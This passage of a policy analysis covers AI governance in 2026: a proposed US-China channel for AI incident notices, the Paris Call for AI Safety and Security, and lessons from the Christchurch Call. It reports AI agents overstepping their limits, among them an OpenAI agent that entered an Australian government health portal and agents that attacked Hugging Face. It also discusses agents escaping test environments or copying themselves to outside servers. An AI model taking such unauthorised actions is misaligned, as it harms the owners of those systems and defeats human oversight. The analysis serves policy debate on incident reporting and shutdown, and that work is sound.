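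The time limit is difficult to set, as a real case shows. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was collecting medical data entered an Australian government health portal. OpenAI found the intrusion in August and told Australia by email on 10 September, CCTV News reports. A limit that started at discovery would have shortened only the delay between discovery and notification, while one that started at the intrusion would have expired before OpenAI knew about it.

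In the hospital case, suppose the company takes five days to report to Washington after discovering the intrusion, the limit the EU code sets for a serious cybersecurity breach. US officials then take two days to decide what to say, and Beijing hears on day 14. A faster line between the capitals would save minutes or hours, while a law requiring companies to report within one day would save four days.

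But the hospital knew on day 2, so the channel would be more useful if the governments could also use it to ask questions. China could ask on day 3 whether an American developer had lost control of an agent, and Washington could then ask the few companies able to build such an agent. This would work only if each government committed to replying. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

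Both sides would worry about what a notice reveals. An explanation of how the agent got in would also show how to get in again, and the hospital's answer would expose its weaknesses. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects such information. A first notice could be limited to the time, the system affected, whether anyone has stopped the agent, and a statement that the government did not order the intrusion. China could not check that last statement, and a government could use it to disguise an attack as an accident. But if a government were caught doing this, nobody would believe its next notice, even if it were true.

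Triolo says both countries would first need domestic systems that make large AI companies report serious incidents. In October, Clayton was still considering whether to require such reports in the United States. Until such rules exist, the two governments can share through the channel only what companies choose to disclose.

### The companies at the dinner

Company executives attended events around the talks but had no published role in the talks themselves. Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended the summits in Beijing and Washington, and he and Elon Musk sat at the main table at the September state dinner. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, listed Sam Altman of OpenAI and Tim Cook of Apple among the other expected guests. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told CCTV News that "we" had discussed something like a red telephone, but it is unclear with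 whom.

Anthropic and OpenAI have called for cooperation with China on safety while restricting access to their products there and urging the United States to protect its lead, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told The Straits Times in September that the notification plan did not involve the private sector. This gap is serious because only the developers can tell officials how quickly they would notice an escaped agent. The two governments could invite American and Chinese developers to a joint exercise based on a scenario like the hospital case. The exercise would show where notices are delayed without requiring anyone to reveal a model.

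### Whether a channel is enough

McGuire told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, that September's results might be close to the most that US–China relations would allow. He said China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Campbell likewise thinks a sweeping agreement to slow AI is unlikely, but sees an opening for cooperation on the worst risks (*The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, 2026).

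Even people who want only modest steps disagree about whether trust has to come first. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, expects substance "only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues, in effect, that an alert system requires only that both countries admit they are vulnerable. Sun has the better argument about accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, when they trusted each other very little.

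Others would start by agreeing on what is dangerous. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* (Li Yan, 2026) proposes a system of warnings and incident notices, together with red lines for high-risk behaviour. Li directs the technology and cybersecurity institute at the state-backed China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations. Officials could begin with a short list of events, such as an agent entering a hospital, a power grid or a military network, without first agreeing on a theory of AI risk, although shared terms would make a threshold easier to write.

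Supporters of binding limits, including the MIRI team, can object that a channel is used only after something has gone wrong. An early warning may not help much if nobody can stop the agents. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, rejects limits because China has "already rejected" a slowdown and the United States could not check its promises anyway. "We don't have trust and we can't verify", he told Fox News. The lack of trust and verification is a much weaker objection to an alert system than to a limit on training.

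His claim about China may be too simple. Li, a researcher, describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma and asks whether the two countries can find a way to control the pace of development together. Li's article is not an offer from Beijing, but it suggests a question that American negotiators could ask the Chinese side in the dialogue with little to lose.

### Countries outside the channel

Two governments can set up an incident channel faster than 150 can, but the countries they leave out may be the ones that need a warning. The health portal that OpenAI's agent entered was Australian, and a channel between the US and China would not have helped the Australian government.

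China has its own difficulty with a two-power arrangement, because it says the United Nations should lead on AI. The Hong Kong news service ET Net (2026) reported that at a press briefing on 28 September, a foreign reporter suggested the new mechanism reflected the American preference for a narrow deal on safety and warnings. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that China still wanted the UN to be the main forum and was also willing to talk to the Americans. In November another spokesperson, Mao Ning, criticised "closed and exclusive" circles in AI (China News Service, 2026, translated). She had been asked about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, but governments outside the US–China dialogue could also apply the phrase to that dialogue.

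The argument for starting with only the United States and China is that their companies build most of the systems likely to cause an incident. That justifies having them join first, but not excluding other countries permanently. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments took five months to adopt a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It requires a state to warn, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, any country that a release of radiation may affect, and to keep a contact point available at all times. Washington and Beijing could apply the same principle to their channel and notify whichever country an AI agent has entered.

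## The Paris Call of November 2026: governments and companies sign one text

While the United States and China worked on a bilateral incident channel, other governments looked for a text that more countries could join. On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission called for tighter control of the most capable AI models. No company signed their statement. Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France persuaded about ten AI companies to join governments in signing a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. On several points, the companies agreed to less than the leaders had asked for in September.

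### The September call and the United Nations

Norway and Finland led the September effort, whose text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses "capability thresholds". Detecting those crossings would require measuring what each new model can do, which is harder than counting chips.

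The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The leaders were therefore asking for mandatory tests at companies that mostly answer to other governments.

The United Nations already has a forum for such discussions, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created it by resolution in August 2025, together with a scientific panel of 40 experts. The resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. At these meetings, governments, companies and researchers can compare their policies, and the two co-chairs summarise the discussion. Governments can also look for common ground on priorities before a UN review of digital policy in 2027. But the Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate a treaty or set up inspections, and the resolution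 limits it to non-military AI.

Participants in the Dialogue could therefore discuss the institution the September leaders had in mind, but creating it would take a new decision by the General Assembly or a separate treaty. The United States has no veto in the Assembly, but President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). Without the US government's help, an institution could hardly verify what American companies do. The companies sounded more willing the next day, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Security Council that they wanted common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

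### What each group promised in Paris

Macron held his meeting on 9 November, partly by video, with about 50 politicians, executives and researchers. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the French presidency described the result as the first declaration to unite company commitments behind an international response to the risks of advanced models. This somewhat overstates its novelty, since sixteen companies had made safety promises in Seoul in 2024. The newer feature is that governments and companies made promises to each other in the same document.

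The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full wording. Some promises apply to everyone, while others apply only to policy makers or to developers of frontier models. The promises also differ in their verbs. Others can later check whether a signatory has done what it "commits" to do, but a signatory that "recognizes" the importance of something promises no further action.

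| Who | "Commit" or "agree" | "Recognize" or "acknowledge" |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | Build a common framework for evaluating models and managing risks; publish non-sensitive findings; comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | The value of sharing information on serious incidents |
| Policy makers | Offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | The need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage |
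| Developers | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks; support outside evaluation where appropriate; have ways to shut models down; work on a clear governance structure | The risk when people strip safeguards from models; the importance of continuous risk management |

The effect of the promise to comply with national standards depends on the country. The promise sounds the strictest because it covers the whole life of a model and includes independent evaluation, but in the European Union it mostly repeats the law. Where a government has set no standards, a company has nothing to comply with. An authority can also "recognize" a standard that companies wrote themselves.

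Governments promised little of their own beyond the whistleblower channels. ABC Color, describing the French communiqué, reported that policy makers committed to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. In the signed text, they only recognise the need to do so. ABC Color also reported that developers would inform the public about their models' risks, but the text does not specify to whom they must disclose them. A company could argue that a confidential report to a regulator is enough.

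The shared publication of test results may be more useful than it looks, because at present two laboratories can test for the same danger and publish figures that nobody can compare. Signatories agreed to use a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold testing methods as well as results. The text gives a supporting role to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies that includes the American one. American specialists could therefore help with the methods even though their government has not signed. Each signatory would still decide which findings were too sensitive to publish.

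### Shutdown, outside evaluation and incidents

Under the Paris Call, developers commit to "fail-safe mechanisms" for shutting down a model's operations, including during training and internal use. Covering models before they go on sale is valuable because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were still being tested.

However, the developers promise only to have the mechanism, and no event obliges them to use it. The examples include "restrictions" and "pauses", so a company might comply by limiting a model's internet access. A shutdown mechanism also does little good until someone notices the problem, which OpenAI was slow to do in July.

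The clause covers only operations within the developer's control. That limit is reasonable for companies such as Mistral that let people download some of their models, because a company cannot switch off a downloaded copy. But an agent that has copied itself to an outside server may also be beyond its developer's control, and people who worry about losing control of AI fear that case most. A stronger clause would name who can order a shutdown, set a maximum time for it and require regular drills.

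The evaluation clause contains more exceptions. Developers support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence adds that this should happen "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that releases a powerful model without an outside test can say that a test was not appropriate, that the risk was too small to justify one, or that it has never worked with outside evaluators and is keeping to its existing practice. Elsewhere, the text makes a general promise of independent evaluation but ties it to national standards. The September leaders had asked for mandatory tests with no such exceptions.

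In the first sentence on incidents, all three groups are "committed" to information sharing and early warning, but in the sentence that describes the work, they only recognise the value of better reporting. The scope is still broad, including reports between companies, between governments, and between a company and a government, as well as "precursor signals" that appear before any harm. If one laboratory found that its agents were looking for a way out of a test environment, it could warn its rivals before any agent escaped. The planned channel between Washington and Beijing, by contrast, would carry notices only between the two governments.

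But signatories have not agreed on what makes an incident serious, and the text has no reporting deadlines like those in the EU code. OpenAI's late warning to Australia about the health portal would not have broken any term of the Paris Call.

The Paris Call also weakens the September leaders' proposal for an institution. Its signatories see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and what its scope could be. A government could satisfy this by exploring the question and concluding that no mechanism is needed.

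### What the text leaves out

The Paris Call contains no compute threshold, capability limit or other number. It also does not define a frontier model, which leaves some signatories' duties unclear. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, and Synthesia, which makes video presenters, could plausibly argue that the promises by "developers of frontier models" do not apply to them.

The text sets no deadlines, although the signatories agree on the urgency of "tangible and immediate results". They list verification among the urgent areas, but none of the commitments that follow covers it. The text assigns no body to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking a commitment. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) observes that the French communiqué had no timetable or sanctions regime either. Even under national law, a court would find it hard to rule that a company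 had broken a promise to do something "where appropriate".

### Who signed, and who held the pen

The list in the Dutch government's publication, dated 10 November, names nine states and nine companies:

- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

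This official list wrongly includes Japan. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said on 10 November that the government had decided not to join, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). The nine states listed are exactly those whose leaders attended, including the host, so an official may have copied the attendance list. ABC Color's *Macron pide prohibir "ciertos usos" de la IA* (2026) counts ten companies and six states, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names the same six states and identifies the tenth company as Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. Six is the safest count of states, and the British and Sierra Leonean signatures need confirmation from those governments.

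Of those six, only France had not signed in September. Germany, Spain, Singapore, Australia and eleven other countries from the September call appear on neither Paris list, and neither does the European Commission. Macron added the companies as signatories but began with far fewer governments. The declaration remains open, so some of those missing may still join.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, as Stanciuc reported on 10 November, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. No Chinese developer is listed as a signatory, and neither is xAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed even though the US government did not, which they could not have done with a treaty.

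French officials probably drafted the declaration, since France hosted the meeting and published the text. Neither the declaration nor the press accounts of the communiqué name the drafters or describe how companies commented. The timing suggests that most of the text was written in advance. The video meeting began at 2 p.m. in Paris, and the Élysée posted its *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) at 8.35 that evening. Yet the text describes what "today's discussions" had highlighted, much as the first American draft at Camp David described an agreement that did not yet exist. The evaluation clause repeats "appropriate", and it looks as if several people added protections to the same sentence, but it is unclear whether they worked for companies or governments.

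Kihara said that Tokyo received the meeting schedule only in the second half of the previous week, according to UA.News' *Japan's Takaichi calls for international AI cooperation*. If the draft arrived at the same time, Japanese officials had only a few days to consult their ministries and companies. But the reason Kihara gave for staying out was that Japan should not prejudge any particular approach at this stage. Japan shared the text's aims but apparently found it too definite, even with its many exceptions. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the meeting that countries could supervise AI in different ways. She also promoted the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched through the G7 in 2023.

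### What followed the Christchurch Call

France had helped write a similar text before. On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Fewer than 200 people watched live, but Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the next 24 hours. Two months later Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's prime minister, and Macron launched the Christchurch Call in Paris. Seventeen countries, the European Commission and eight technology companies joined at the start.

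The Christchurch Call is structured much like the Paris Call, with some promises made by governments, some by companies and some by both. It is voluntary and has no penalties. Companies promised to prevent people from uploading terrorist content, reduce the risks of livestreaming and publish regular reports. Governments and companies also promised to develop a joint response for the hours after an attack.

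The companies acted quickly on that last promise. In September 2019 they announced that the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry group they had founded in 2017, would become an independent organisation with its own staff. Its members share digital fingerprints of terrorist videos, so one site can recognise a file that another has removed. They also adopted a protocol for alerting each other during an attack.

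The protocol had its first real use that October, after a gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, and broadcast the attack on the streaming site Twitch. About 2,200 people saw the video before Twitch removed it. In May 2022 another gunman broadcast his attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Twitch stopped the broadcast within two minutes of the first shots, but viewers had already saved copies, and one copy posted on another site was viewed more than three million times.

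This is fairly good evidence that companies got faster at responding, though it does not show how much the Christchurch Call contributed. Australia had passed a criminal law on violent videos a month before the launch, and the EU later required sites to remove terrorist content within one hour of an order. After the publicity of 2019, the companies would probably have improved their systems even without the Call. The Call's clearest contribution was to give companies and governments a specific joint task and an organisation that could carry it out.

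The Christchurch Call's approach is harder to apply to AI incidents. Reviewers can usually recognise a video of a massacre, but a laboratory may not notice that an agent has escaped. Few companies profit from hosting such a video, whereas an honest evaluation of an AI product could delay a release worth billions of dollars. The Christchurch Call also began with the signatures of the companies that mattered most, Facebook and Google's YouTube, while their parent companies, Meta and Google, are the ones missing from the Paris Call.

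The United States stayed out of the Christchurch Call in 2019 over free speech concerns, and joined in 2021 under President Biden. A government can therefore change its mind about a text like this without renegotiating it. Voluntary texts also need someone to maintain them. In 2024 France and New Zealand handed the work of the Christchurch Call to a non-profit foundation. The Paris Call has no secretariat, and its signatories have not announced who will run the repository.

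### Whether a weak text is worth having

Stanciuc reports that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, and also notes that the text sets no shared limits on risk. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) describes CeSIA as an independent non-profit that advises on policy and does technical research. CeSIA was one of three organisations behind that campaign, in which more than 200 prominent people asked governments to reach a political agreement by the end of 2026 on forbidden uses and behaviour of AI.

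InfoCom's *Παγκόσμια συμμαχία απαιτεί δεσμευτικά όρια* (2025) reported that the campaign's supporters welcomed voluntary company commitments but considered them insufficient. One of their proposed bans covered systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without explicit human approval. They also wanted people to be able to switch off any AI system immediately if they lost meaningful control of it. Seven weeks before the campaign's deadline, the Paris signatories adopted part of the shutdown idea but none of the bans, so CeSIA's complaint is justified when measured against what it had asked for.

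Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had argued in September that governments should use their own laws. He wanted every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm and bar companies from its market if they fail basic safety requirements. He also wanted a halt to AI that improves itself. A country can pass such laws without any other government's consent, and they could reach Google and Meta wherever they do business. But a small country that excluded a leading model would lose access to it and might have little effect on how the developer trains the next one.

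A defender of the Paris Call can argue that stricter wording would have lost the companies whose information governments need. Macron described his wider efforts that week as the beginning of regulation for frontier AI, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). He wanted a European law next and intended to press the Americans and Canadians to follow. Governments have strengthened a weak agreement before. The ozone convention of 1985 required no cuts, and the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. That worked partly because the main producing countries took part in both negotiations, whereas the two governments whose companies lead in AI have so far not joined the Paris Call.

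The text was also probably weaker than it had to be. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already accepted outside evaluation, with narrower exceptions, in the EU code, and OpenAI and Anthropic did so again in the White House accord. In Paris that same week, Macron said that companies would accept an audit and certification before their models reached children, as part of a separate charter on children and AI that OpenAI and Anthropic were due to join. Developers that could accept a compulsory check for one group of users could probably have accepted a firmer evaluation clause in the main text.

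The signatories could make the Paris Call more useful without reopening the text by agreeing on a common form for incident reports, appointing someone to run the repository and publishing each company's progress every year. Six governments and ten companies could do this faster than a UN conference. A wider agreement will need another forum, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker one during his country's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The United States, China and Japan are all G20 members, but the group normally works by consensus, so any one of them could block a clause that it avoided in Paris by not signing.
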